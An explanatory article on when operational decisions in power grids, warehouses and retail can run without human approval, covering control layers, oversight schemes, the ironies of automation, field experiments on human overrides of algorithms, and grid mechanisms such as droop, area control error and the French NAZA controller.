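# Automating operational decisions in infrastructure and logistics: when it is safe to run without human oversight

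## What does it mean to run operations without human oversight?

An operational decision is a recurring choice that a person or a machine makes while a system is running, such as how much power a generator produces, how hot a furnace burns, or when a shop reorders stock. People still make the much less frequent decisions about design and policy, such as whether to build a new transmission line. Machines have made operational decisions for a long time. *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* (Dall'Anese, Simpson-Porco and colleagues, 2026) traces the speed governors on power-station generators back to the spinning-ball device that James Watt adopted for steam engines in the 18th century.

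Running an automated system "without human oversight" almost always means that nobody approves or watches each action. People still choose the equipment, set its limits, review what it did and answer for the damage. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA and ASD's ACSC, 2025), joint guidance from the US and Australian cyber-security agencies and seven partner bodies, states, "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety." Operational technology is the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment, and functional safety here means keeping that equipment from harming people or property. Even an "unmanned" warehouse may still need people in an emergency. *An Emergency Disposal Decision-making Method with Human–Machine Collaboration* (2023) defines an unmanned warehouse as one that stores, picks, moves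 and sorts goods without human labour, then proposes a way for people and machines to handle its emergencies together, such as broken conveyors and cargo fires.

### Layers of control, from milliseconds to days

The time available for a decision limits what a person could add to it, so it is useful to sort operational decisions by how long they can wait. The power grid is the clearest example. Suppose a large generator fails. Demand now exceeds supply, and the frequency of the alternating current, normally 50 or 60 cycles a second depending on the country, starts to drop. The other generators are heavy spinning machines, and as they slow down they immediately release some of their stored energy, which slows the drop. Over the next few seconds, their governors feed more energy to the turbines and stop the drop, but the frequency settles below its normal value. A central program called automatic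 generation control then adjusts the generators' output targets over tens of seconds to minutes, until the frequency is back to normal and the power flowing between regions matches the schedule. After that, the grid operator recalculates how much each plant should produce, partly to cut costs and partly to restore the reserves used in the earlier steps.

*On an Information and Control Architecture for Future Electric Energy Systems* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gives timescales for these loops and for the faster and slower ones on either side. Modern protection relays, which detect a fault and cut off the faulty part, usually act in less than 50 milliseconds. Automatic generation control works on a scale of 30 seconds to 20 minutes. US grid operators typically run economic dispatch, the least-cost division of output among generators, every five minutes. Unit commitment, the choice of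 which generators to switch on, happens days to hours ahead.

A robotic warehouse, where small vehicles carry shelves of goods to picking stations, has similar layers. *Push, Stop, and Replan* (2020), a paper on robot routing, describes three: a management system that queues tasks, a middle layer that picks a robot for each task, and a bottom layer that computes collision-free paths. The times in the warehouse column below fit less closely than those for the grid.

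| Layer | Time scale | Grid example | Warehouse example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protection | milliseconds | a relay disconnects a faulty line | a robot starts to brake for an obstacle |
| Regulation | seconds, sometimes minutes | governors and automatic generation control hold the frequency | robots keep to collision-free paths |
| Supervision | minutes | economic dispatch resets generator output | software gives each waiting task to a robot |
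| Scheduling | hours to days | unit commitment picks tomorrow's generators | the warehouse plans deliveries of new stock |

Factories use a similar hierarchy. OPC Foundation's *ISA-95 Summary* describes an industry standard in which automatic control systems respond in fractions of a second, while the level above them, which handles maintenance, quality checks and inventory movement, works on timescales from seconds to days.

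In the top two rows of the table, a person is usually too slow to intervene. *Decision Rules for Robotic Mobile Fulfillment Systems* (2018) gives its simulated robots a top speed of 1.5 metres a second and a deceleration of 0.5 metres per second squared, so a robot at full speed needs three seconds and 2.25 metres to stop. If a supervisor took two seconds to notice the danger and press a button, the robot would travel three metres before it began to brake. A real robot may brake harder, but it would still travel those three metres first. The number of robots is also a problem. According to *Co-Design of Topology, Scheduling, and Path Planning in Automated Warehouses* (2023), automated warehouses often have hundreds of robots, and almost all of these warehouses keep order with fixed traffic rules on a network of virtual roads.

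When a decision can wait minutes or longer, there is time to ask a person, but practice varies. *A multilayer, multi-timescale model approach for economic and frequency control* (2020) places automatic reactions in the fastest layer and describes slower controls as "typically subject to active human decisions". That division seems too simple for a grid that runs automatic generation control. In *Multi-scale Transactive Control In Interconnected Bulk Power Systems* (2017), the automatic program does the minute-by-minute balancing and dispatchers supplement it by hand. A large decision can also contain smaller ones. In *RAWSim-O* (2017), a warehouse simulator, a single restocking order triggers choices of station, shelf, robot and storage place, and a manager who approved the order would see none of them.

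The layers work because each fast loop has normally settled before the next slower one acts. Engineers can therefore design each loop separately, assuming that the faster ones have settled. This separation in time may shrink. Batteries, solar farms and wind farms connect to the grid through inverters, programmable electronics that respond much faster than a turbine, and Dall'Anese and colleagues examine designs that would move some minute-scale corrections to the seconds layer. If grids adopt them, dispatchers would have less time to step in than they do now.

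### Approving, watching, setting limits, auditing

A person can approve each action before it happens, watch and interrupt, set limits in advance, or audit the results afterwards. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes the first of these from the rest by what happens if the person does nothing. The person is a "gate" if the system waits, and a "switch" if it carries on, able to redirect the process but not necessary to it. At level 5 of an influential scale of automation, the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes within a limited time. The scale treats this difference as one more step, but an operator who is away from the desk blocks the action at level 5 and lets it through at level 6.

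Baum and Laux distinguish watching from auditing by whether the person can still step in before the decision takes effect, however many hours that takes. For example, a clerk is overseeing a wholesaler's purchase orders if the day's orders are held overnight so that the clerk can pull out any that look wrong. Reviewing the orders after they have gone out can only improve later orders.

Limits set in advance matter most when the action is too fast for any other kind of oversight. Baum and Laux give the example of automatic emergency braking in a car. The driver can't correct the braking in time, but someone can set its sensitivity and the distance at which it triggers, then revise those settings after seeing how the car behaves. The same is true of a protection relay. One person can also have several of these roles with the same machine, such as approving a car's lane changes but only being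 able to override its route.

Sources use the terms for human oversight inconsistently. Baum and Laux use "human on the loop" for setting limits and auditing as well as for live monitoring. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) has a separate term, "over the loop", for people who set objectives and review overall performance. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) finds at least three origins for "human in the loop": in aviation the human prevents harm, in the debate on autonomous weapons the human authorises an attack, and in machine learning the human's feedback helps to train the model.

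The simplest classification uses three terms. A human is in the loop when an action cannot go ahead until a person approves it. A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can interrupt. A human is out of the loop when nobody approves or watches each action, though people still set the limits and review the results.

### Two schemes for infrastructure

Two recent papers sort the possible arrangements specifically for infrastructure, and they cut the matter differently. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, distinguish four modes:

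- Fully automated, with no routine human role, for routine running and for actions such as stopping a cascade of electrical failures, where people are too slow.
- Human on the loop, for steady operation and for predicting when equipment will need maintenance.
- Human in the loop, for decisions with grave consequences. Their examples are restoring service and reconfiguring a network.
- Human in command, where people define the goals, safety limits and escalation thresholds. They intend this for crises and disaster recovery.

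They expect one installation to switch between modes or run several at once. Even the fully automated mode stays within preset safety limits and has a fallback.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to divide work between a human operator and software, with power grids, railways and air traffic in mind. Under "AI-assisted full human control", the software gathers information and may suggest options, but the human carries out the action. Under "joint human-AI decision-making", both can observe, decide and act independently, so each has to keep the other informed of who is doing what. Under "full AI-based control", the software performs whole functions by itself, and the operator combines them to complete a task. If something fails, the system has to drop back to a lower level of automation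 at which the operator can intervene in detail.

Sharma and Pursiainen classify automation by who can stop an action, while Leyli-abadi and colleagues classify it by how the work is divided, so the two schemes only partly match. Joint decision-making has no counterpart among Sharma and Pursiainen's four modes, because the human works alongside the AI with their own controls instead of approving or supervising its actions. "Full AI-based control" sounds like the fully automated mode, but it includes an operator who directs the functions, which makes it closer to human on the loop. Human in command is hardly a separate alternative to the other three modes, since even in the fully automated mode someone set the safety limits and was therefore in command as Sharma and Pursiainen use the term.

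So far, the most cautious arrangement is the one that has been deployed. Leyli-abadi and colleagues apply their scheme to GridOptions, one of the first AI-based decision aids in the control room of a transmission operator (a company that runs a high-voltage grid). The tool proposes several plans for relieving overloaded lines over the next 24 hours. Operators choose a plan and carry it out themselves, and the paper argues for more automation only after the tool has proved reliable, robust and explainable.

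### Three kinds of automated decision-maker

In fixed-rule automation, engineers wrote down the system's behaviour in advance. Examples include protection relays and the step-by-step logic in factory controllers. Economic dispatch is also fixed-rule automation. No engineer could work out its answer by hand, but people wrote the goal (least cost) and the constraints (the limits of each line and generator), and anybody with the data can check an answer against them.

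A learned controller gets its behaviour from training on past data or in simulation. Some modern industrial controllers run small pre-trained models for jobs such as load balancing, according to CISA and ASD's ACSC. Engineers usually can't tell from inspecting a trained model what it will do in a given situation, so they rely on testing. The model can also become less accurate after installation because of what engineers call drift, when the plant changes and the incoming data no longer resemble the training data.

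An AI agent plans and takes actions through software tools. It is usually built around a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots. Developers normally build some randomness into these models, so the same input may produce different outputs. An agent with access to an ordering system and a maintenance calendar can also combine them in ways that nobody listed beforehand, so there is much more behaviour to test. In their December 2025 guidance, the agencies place predictive models in the layers near the machinery, and language models typically in the business systems above.

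The type of system doesn't determine how closely people oversee it. The relay, the simplest device here, acts without human approval, while the far more sophisticated GridOptions carries out nothing by itself.

### A thermostat, a feeder switch and a city-wide load cut

Whether a decision can safely run unattended depends on a few properties. Three examples of decisions that machines can make illustrate them. A thermostat turns the heating in a house on and off. A feeder switch connects or disconnects a feeder, the local line that carries power from a substation to a neighbourhood. A city-wide load cut disconnects a large share of a city's customers at once to protect the rest of the grid when generation falls short.

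The stakes of a decision are the size, spread and reversibility of the harm it can do if wrong. A bad thermostat makes one household cold. A bad feeder operation may cut power to some streets or a few thousand homes. A mistaken load cut affects traffic lights, lifts, water pumps and people on medical equipment at home.

Reversibility is how fully and quickly someone can undo the result. It is easy to misjudge because undoing an action may not undo the harm. An operator who closes a feeder switch by mistake can reopen it moments later, but a crew repairing the line may already have been injured or killed. Xie and colleagues report that restoring a grid after an outage takes hours or days, and longer if equipment is severely damaged.

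The operating envelope is the stated range of conditions in which somebody has shown that the system works. For the thermostat, it covers nearly every day of the year. For the feeder switch, it covers the network layouts and loads that engineers checked. A new solar farm that pushes power backwards along the line could create conditions outside that range. For a city-wide load cut, engineers have to rely largely on simulation because they can hardly rehearse one.

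Novelty is how much the present case differs from anything people have tested. The situation may be new, as when a familiar relay encounters a fault its designers never considered, or the technology may be new, as when a newly trained controller takes over a familiar job. Sharma and Pursiainen worry mostly about new situations, because they doubt that systems trained on past data can cope with crises unlike any in the record.

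A safe state is a condition that causes no further harm and that a person or an automatic mechanism can put the system into. A warehouse robot is usually in a safe state when it is stopped. Turning a thermostat off is also safe, except in a hard frost, when the pipes may burst. Opening a feeder switch causes a local outage, but it leaves a dead line that a crew can safely approach once they have confirmed that no other source feeds it. The load cut has no safe state, because cutting power hurts people and holding back may let the failure spread.

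These properties explain an apparent conflict between the sources. Sharma and Pursiainen require human approval for restoration and reconfiguration, whereas Xie and colleagues describe equipment on local networks that already finds a fault, isolates it and reroutes power automatically. Both positions are reasonable, because "reconfiguration" covers anything from one feeder to a whole region, where the stakes are much higher.

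The load cut is the hardest of the three. Its stakes are a strong reason to ask a person first, but a grid that is short of power can collapse within seconds, so operators have automatic as well as manual load shedding. For automatic shedding, engineers have to decide in advance what grid frequency will trigger it and which districts will lose power.

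## What does a human overseer add, and when does supervision fail?

People usually give four reasons for keeping someone in charge of an automated system. An overseer may know things that the sensors don't detect, for example that a supplier's drivers are about to strike. An overseer can weigh goals that nobody wrote into the program, for example when deciding whether a hospital's delivery should go ahead of a more profitable one. When the automation stops, somebody has to run the process by hand and restart the system. And if the system causes harm, a person can answer for it, which a machine can't.

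*The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that engineers tend to treat the variability of human behaviour as a fault to remove or control, but that few of their usual remedies, including training, procedures and automation itself, would work without it. Whether an overseer contributes any of this useful variability depends on the job that the automation leaves them.

### How automation makes the operator's job harder

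*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes the best-known argument that automation undermines its own supervisors. The paper is mainly about process plants, such as chemical works. It describes a designer who thinks of the operator as unreliable and automates as much of the job as possible. The operator keeps whatever the designer couldn't work out how to automate. This tends to include the hardest parts, and often nobody has thought about how a person would do them. In practice, the operator has to watch the automation and take over when it fails.

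Taking over from an automatic controller requires manual skill. Bainbridge cites studies of operators moving a process to a new level, such as a higher temperature. Experienced operators made very few adjustments and the process moved smoothly to its target, while inexperienced operators made it swing above and below the target. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching an automatic controller may now perform like a beginner. If the temperature starts to swing, they may not be able to tell whether the plant is faulty or they turned the valve too far. Operators also usually take over because something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation.

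Overseers also need to know how the plant behaves, which people learn mainly by acting on it and seeing what happens. They recall this knowledge easily only if they use it often. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day depended on people who had once run them by hand, and that their successors would never acquire the same understanding. Few of those people can still be working more than forty years later.

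Even a skilled operator needs time to catch up with what the plant is doing. Bainbridge notes that operators of manually controlled plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. This let them form predictions and provisional decisions, which are more useful than a list of readings. Someone who takes over from a machine in an emergency has to act without those predictions and decisions. Bainbridge's evidence is a working habit, which is weaker than a timed experiment, and a simple process may require much less time. Still, a grid operator that runs economic dispatch every five minutes would complete three to six rounds in 15 to 30 minutes.

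Citing vigilance studies by Mackworth (1950), Bainbridge says that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Alarms are therefore needed to detect problems, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm is broken. Making operators write the readings in a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. An automatic controller may also hide a developing fault. If a tank has a slow leak, a controller that holds the level steady will keep adding water, and the operator will see a normal level until the pump can't keep up.

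Bainbridge's most serious objection is that the operator can't check the computer's decisions in real time. Companies automate a decision because a computer can make it faster and take more into account, so the operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If the company automated the decision because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why that judgement should be good enough to overrule the computer.

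The argument is strongest for someone who watches a system live and has to take over quickly. It is much weaker for a clerk who holds a wholesaler's orders overnight, because the clerk has hours to find out the facts and works through a list of real decisions instead of waiting for a rare alarm.

### Do people and algorithms decide better together?

One way to keep people involved is to have the machine recommend and the person decide. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, most of which used this arrangement. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. Because scoring differed between tasks, the paper compared results using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the individual scores.

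Combinations of people and AI outperformed people working alone by 0.64, a fairly large difference. On average, though, they did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination did better than both, by 0.46, but when the AI alone outperformed the people, adding a person made the result worse by 0.54.

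Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one study. Both tasks used the same layout and an equally accurate AI, and participants made the final choice.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 73% | 81% | 90% |

With the hotel reviews, accuracy fell by four points when people joined in, so they must have introduced more errors than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. This hypothesis fits both rows, but the study didn't test it separately.

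Automation bias is the habit of accepting a machine's suggestion without looking for further evidence. Vaccaro and colleagues call it overreliance, and note that people also make the opposite mistake of ignoring good advice. Designers often try to correct both by showing the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer, but on average neither made a significant difference in these experiments. Checking a machine also takes effort. Bainbridge describes a study by Ephrath (1980) in which operators performed worse with computer help because they made the decisions anyway and had to check the computer as well.

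It is unclear how far the pooled result applies to a control room. Results varied enormously between experiments, and researchers mostly used their own test tasks and software. They measured performance over a series of cases, but a plant keeps an overseer mainly for the rare case that the controller gets badly wrong. The AI systems tested are also old. If newer ones outperform their supervisors at more tasks and the same pattern holds, human involvement would reduce performance more often, but that is an extrapolation.

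The experiments also provide little evidence about dividing the work between a person and an AI. In more than 95% of the combinations, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average gain was 0.22, but the interval ranged from a sizeable loss to a large gain.

### Overrides in shops and warehouses

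Retailers have provided better evidence about real decisions, because they can ignore overrides in some places and compare the profits. At one US seller of car parts, a tool flagged underperforming products for removal from stores, and buyers overruled it more than half of the time. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, found that these overrides reduced profit by 5.77%, although they increased it for products that were new to the market.

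*In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), published by Kushwaha's own university, George Mason, reports that the experiment ran for 12 months, covered more than 30,000 products, and showed a gain of more than 23% on new products. The overall effect was negative because the vast majority of the parts were mature or in decline.

Kesavan and Kushwaha think the buyers did better on new products because they had information the tool lacked. A new part has no sales history. But while a car is under warranty, its owner gets replacement parts through a dealer, who buys them from the original manufacturer. The manufacturer therefore learns early which parts are selling, and the buyers talked to manufacturers all the time.

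*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports the opposite overall result from a later experiment at a spare-parts chain, where buyers could change the demand forecast that went into a stocking algorithm. Their changes raised profit by 4.92% compared with leaving the algorithm alone. These buyers supplied information and the algorithm still worked out the stock, whereas the buyers in the earlier experiment overruled the final decision. That difference may explain the better result, but neither experiment compared the two arrangements directly.

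Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele's web appendix sets out when a human change makes a forecast more accurate. Call the algorithm's error ε and the buyer's change η. The error after the change is ε + η, and its variance is:

var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2 cov(ε, η)

Here var(η) is the noise that the buyer adds. The variance falls only if the buyer tends to push against the algorithm's error, which makes the covariance negative, and the covariance is larger in size than half of var(η). In the experiment, var(η) was 2,361 and the covariance was −2,065, so the variance fell by about 1,770. A buyer who knows something useful can still make the forecast worse if the change adds too much noise.

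New products again benefited most. The buyers' changes cut the average squared forecast error from 5.98 to 2.35 for new products, but only from 2.26 to 2.25 for established ones. Changes to established products can still be worthwhile, because they increased profit on those with high margins, although some low-margin groups lost money. Buyers made larger changes to established products when the margin was high, so perhaps they took more care where there was more money to gain.

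*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a company can tell helpful overrides from harmful ones beforehand. The study took place at Zalando, an online fashion retailer where three of the four authors worked. An algorithm sets a discount for each product in each country, and category managers can override it. The first experiment targeted the half of overrides that the company's software predicted would have the worst effect on the profit margin. Blocking these overrides on a random selection of products for 15 days raised profit by 237%. The direction of the effect is clear, but its size is hard to interpret because the baseline combines a profitable group of products with a loss-making one.

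The second experiment covered about 650,000 products. Blocking all overrides on a random selection of them for 13 days had no significant effect on profit. But when the researchers separated the overrides by predicted quality, they found that blocking the better half reduced profit. The managers knew about fashion trends that are hard to turn into data, but they set the same discount in every country, while the algorithm could vary it by country. Huelden and colleagues conclude that the company should keep human overrides and use software to screen out the worst of them.

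Warehouses can also use workers' overrides to improve their software. At Alibaba, software tells packers which items to put in which box and in what order. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, sometimes because they had a better solution and sometimes because the instructions were too awkward to follow exactly. Overall, the departures slowed packing. The researchers then changed the software to predict when packers would switch to a larger box and adjust the instructions beforehand. In a randomised trial, this reduced the share of targeted packages for which packers switched boxes from 29.5% to 23.8%, and packers packed the targeted packages 4.5% faster.

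Human changes to automated forecasts and decisions have a mixed record. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that human changes typically helped for only just over half of the products. Raising a forecast was more likely to make it worse, while lowering one usually improved it. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* reports that managers at a large retailer improved forecasts when past data was scarce or uncertainty was high, but could make them worse when under pressure from stakeholders or given the wrong incentives. People don't necessarily do better when more is at stake. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it in bail decisions.

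Removing people has risks. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca recall in *Believing in Analytics* that unsupervised pricing algorithms once listed a textbook at $23 million, and another time priced thousands of products at a penny, costing many small vendors up to £100,000. Almost anyone who looked at those prices would have stopped them, but so would simple upper and lower limits in the software.

### Blame without control

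Besides knowledge and judgment, a human overseer can add accountability, but someone can take responsibility for a system without improving it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that this often happens. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, she argues, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame for a failure that they had little power to prevent, which protects the system and the people who built it. One of her examples is the safety driver in the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The driver's job was to watch the car and take over in an emergency, and when Elish was writing, it was the driver who might face criminal charges.

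Her most detailed example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of water to the steam generators. The reactor shut down automatically and the backup cooling systems started, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. Workers had also left valves on the backup pipes closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators couldn't measure the water level in the reactor directly, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the remaining emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

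The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that it would have been a minor incident "except for human failures". Elish accepts that the operators made it worse, but objects that this account leaves out the people who designed the control room and the managers who kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with the same pipe. The case doesn't clearly support either side of the argument about supervision. The operators had the authority to override an automatic safety system, and the plant would have been better off if they hadn't used it, but they used it because of misleading instrument readings.

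One reply to Elish is that a company can give the supervisor real control by improving the job. Bainbridge proposes alarms that help operators find the source of a problem, since a wall of flashing red lights confuses them. Bainbridge also proposes automatic systems that fail obviously rather than gradually. The fashion chain Zara offers some evidence that such changes affect behaviour. IESE Business School reports that Zara's managers were more likely to override a pricing tool's advice when they had too many recommendations to check. After Zara redesigned the dashboards to give managers clearer feedback on the revenue they achieved, those who had overridden the tool most began to follow it more often.

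This supports the reply only in part, because people who follow a tool more often don't necessarily catch more of its mistakes. Bainbridge herself doubts that a better display would keep operators attentive, because they won't watch any screen closely if the fault it might show almost never happens. But the reply is right to place much of the responsibility for a missed fault on the company if it could have given the operator a working display and a manageable number of alarms, and didn't.

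### When a supervisor can actually help

A supervisor needs enough time, independent information, the authority to act, and regular practice. The evidence is strongest for independent information, which was tested in the randomised experiments in retail. The case for the other three relies more on Bainbridge's reasoning and on accidents.

Whether an operator has enough time to intervene depends on how fast the process can fail. Bainbridge argues that if a failure develops within seconds and without warning, the response has to be automatic, and that if no reliable automatic response exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. If the process can safely wait for several minutes, an operator can work out what is happening and shut it down by hand. In between, operators can sometimes gain time with responses they have practised until they are automatic.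 A procedure that depends on a person fails if events move faster than the person can act, as happened with the manually switched reactors in the Iberian blackout of 2025. Supervision can also fail when many problems occur at once, as when a San Francisco power cut overloaded the remote staff who support driverless taxis.

Without independent information, meaning information that doesn't come from the controller or its sensors, a supervisor can do little more than repeat the controller's reasoning more slowly. The car-parts buyers got theirs from conversations with manufacturers. For control rooms, Bainbridge favours a suggestion to wire the main displays directly to the plant, so that operators can still see the essential readings if the computer fails. If nobody can name anything the supervisor will know that the controller doesn't, the supervisor probably won't improve the controller's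 decisions, but may still be needed to restart it.

A supervisor needs authority over the individual decision that might be wrong. At Zalando, category managers propose discounts, and pricing managers approve or reject them in batches that can contain thousands of products. The pricing managers check only whether the overall discount level fits the country's targets, and they cannot reject a single mistaken price. A supervisor may also have formal authority but be reluctant to use it. Elish suggests that the management climate at Three Mile Island may have discouraged operators who were worried about safety.

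If the automation handles all the routine work, operators need another way to practice. Bainbridge suggests letting them run the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or training them on a simulator if that is impractical. A crude simulator is enough to teach how a process generally behaves, but fast, accurate reactions need a realistic one. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has anticipated, so the training also has to teach general ways of diagnosing problems. Operators get some of this experience on the job at plants with frequent alarms, but not at plants that rarely need intervention. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automated systems may therefore need the greatest investment in operator training.

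## Which decisions on the power grid already run without human approval?

People supervising a power grid have very little time to act, because the wires store almost no energy. Generators and batteries have to supply electricity at the moment customers use it. If supply and demand don't match, the grid's frequency moves away from its normal 50 or 60 hertz (Hz, cycles per second), and if it moves too far, generators disconnect to avoid damage. RTE (2025), the company that runs the French high-voltage grid, contrasts the grid with a road network, which can cope with an overload.

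Machines now do nearly all of the second-by-second balancing of supply and demand without anybody approving each step. Balancing is a shared problem, since every country on the continental European grid has the same frequency. Machines do less of the local work, which includes keeping power lines from overheating and keeping the voltage in each place within a set range. High voltage, a local problem, blacked out Spain and Portugal in April 2025.

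### Relays and governors

A protection relay measures the current and voltage at one point on the grid and opens a circuit breaker, a heavy-duty switch, when they cross a threshold. Some relays wait for a set delay first, so that a brief disturbance can pass. A relay responds only to its own measurements, so one that protects a generator from high voltage will disconnect it even when the rest of the grid badly needs the generator's power.

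Governors respond over the next few seconds. Engineers give each governor a setting called droop, which fixes how much extra power the generator produces for a given fall in frequency. Suppose a 1,000 MW generator on a 50 Hz grid has a droop of 5%, a common value. If frequency fell by 5%, or 2.5 Hz, the governor would raise output by the full 1,000 MW, so for a fall of 0.1 Hz it raises output by 0.1 ÷ 2.5 of that, or 40 MW. All the governors measure the same frequency, so they can share the increase without communicating.

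A governor adds power only while the frequency is low. If the frequency returned to exactly 50 Hz, the governor would withdraw the extra 40 MW and the shortage would come back, so automatic generation control has to restore the frequency to 50 Hz.

Batteries now provide 40 to 50% of the primary reserve France needs, which power stations used to supply alone. Primary reserve is RTE's name for the power that has to arrive within 30 seconds. *Development of a smart electricity grid* (2025), a report by the French energy regulator CRE, lists 689 MW of storage certified to provide it in 2024, compared with a national requirement of 486 MW. The equipment has changed a great deal in ten years, but the response is still automatic.

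### How each area works out its share of the correction

A fall in frequency doesn't show who caused it. Automatic generation control therefore needs a way to decide which part of the grid should make the correction. North American operators divide the grid into balancing areas, each with one operator responsible for matching supply and demand. A computer in each area calculates the area control error (ACE), in megawatts, every few seconds:

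ACE = (NIa − NIs) − 10B(Fa − Fs) − Ime

- NIa is the actual net interchange, which is the power flowing out to neighbouring areas minus the power flowing in.
- NIs is the scheduled net interchange, the amount the area had agreed to send or receive.
- B is the frequency bias, an estimate of how strongly the area responds to a change in frequency, in megawatts per 0.1 Hz. It is negative because the area supplies more power when the frequency falls.
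- The factor of 10 converts B from megawatts per 0.1 Hz to megawatts per hertz.
- Fa is the actual frequency and Fs is the scheduled frequency, both in hertz.
- Ime is a correction for known errors in the meters on the lines between areas.

Suppose an area's exports are 20 MW below schedule, B is −50 MW per 0.1 Hz, the frequency is 0.02 Hz too low, and there is no meter error. Then:

ACE = −20 − 10 × (−50) × (−0.02) − 0 = −20 − 10 = −30 MW

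A negative result means that the area is generating too little, so the program signals the area's generators to produce 30 MW more. This increase is larger than the 20 MW gap in exports because the governors are already adding power. At 0.02 Hz below normal, they should be adding about 10 MW, which will disappear when the frequency recovers.

The frequency term also stops the program from adjusting an area's generators to correct an imbalance in another area. Suppose the neighbouring area loses a generator and the frequency falls by the same 0.02 Hz. The first area's governors add 10 MW, which flows across the border, so its exports are now 10 MW above schedule. Its ACE is 10 − 10 = 0, and the program does not adjust its generators. Without the frequency term, the program would respond to the 10 MW of unplanned exports by reducing generation during a shortage.

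Control-room staff are "on the loop" because they watch the area control error (ACE) and can suspend the program, but don't approve each adjustment. France uses a similar automatic reserve, and batteries already account for 8% of its activations, according to the French energy regulator, CRE.

### Computed dispatch and automatic load shedding

The next layer is economic dispatch, in which a program minimises the total cost of generation while matching output to demand and keeping every plant and line within its limits. If plant i produces Pi megawatts at a cost of ci per megawatt-hour, the total cost is Σ ciPi.

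For example, suppose a city needs 100 MW. A distant plant can supply all of it at €20 per megawatt-hour, while a plant in the city charges €60. If the line between them had no limit, the program would take all 100 MW from the distant plant, at a cost of €2,000 an hour. If the line can carry only 70 MW, the program takes 70 MW from the distant plant and 30 MW from the local one, at a cost of €3,200 an hour. A real program solves the same problem for hundreds of plants and thousands of lines.

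In US electricity markets, the software sends the results to the plants electronically. Operators influence those results mostly by changing the inputs, for example by recording that a line is out of service or by holding a plant at a fixed output.

If generation falls too short for these layers to hold the frequency, automatic load shedding disconnects customers. Relays at substations measure the frequency and open the breakers on feeders that engineers chose in advance. In continental Europe, this begins at 49 Hz and continues in steps if the frequency keeps falling, so that the first cut is no larger than necessary. The scheme depends on the danger appearing as low frequency, which proved important in the Iberian blackout.

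### NAZA, a controller for overloaded lines in France

RTE has recently automated local decisions about how much to reduce wind and solar output. In windy or sunny weather, wind and solar farms can put more power onto the smaller high-voltage lines than those lines can carry. RTE used to handle this with simple rules, such as telling the farms to cut half or all of their output. Its new controller, NAZA ("new adaptive zonal automaton"), reduces their output only as much as the lines require, and no operator approves its individual orders.

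*New Zonal Adaptive Automaton (NAZA)* (Parisot, 2025) describes an automatic controller that sits between two older layers of grid control. Protection relays below it act in milliseconds, and a central control room above it plans from minutes to days ahead. Each NAZA covers about ten substations and acts in seconds, following targets from the control room.

The controller uses model predictive control. At each step, it predicts how the lines will behave under different actions, chooses the cheapest sequence that keeps them within their limits, and carries out only the first action. Then it takes new measurements and starts again. *Zonal congestion management mixing large battery storage systems and generation curtailment* (Straub, Olaru and colleagues, 2018) describes a design of this kind, developed with RTE, and a simulated test on a zone in central France with 22 lines, 11 places where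 the controller could reduce generation, and one battery. The controllers now in service may differ in their details.

The prediction rests on a simple equation for the flow F on each line:

F = F₀ + Σ PTDFₙ × ΔPₙ

F₀ is the measured flow, ΔPₙ is the change in power fed in at point n, and PTDFₙ, the power transfer distribution factor, is the share of that change that appears on the line. Suppose a line is 4 MW over its limit and the factor for a nearby wind farm is 0.8. The controller needs to cut the farm's output by 4 ÷ 0.8 = 5 MW. If the farm was producing 40 MW, the old rule of cutting half would have cut 20 MW, 15 MW more than needed. The controller also has to check the neighbouring lines, because relieving one line can overload another.

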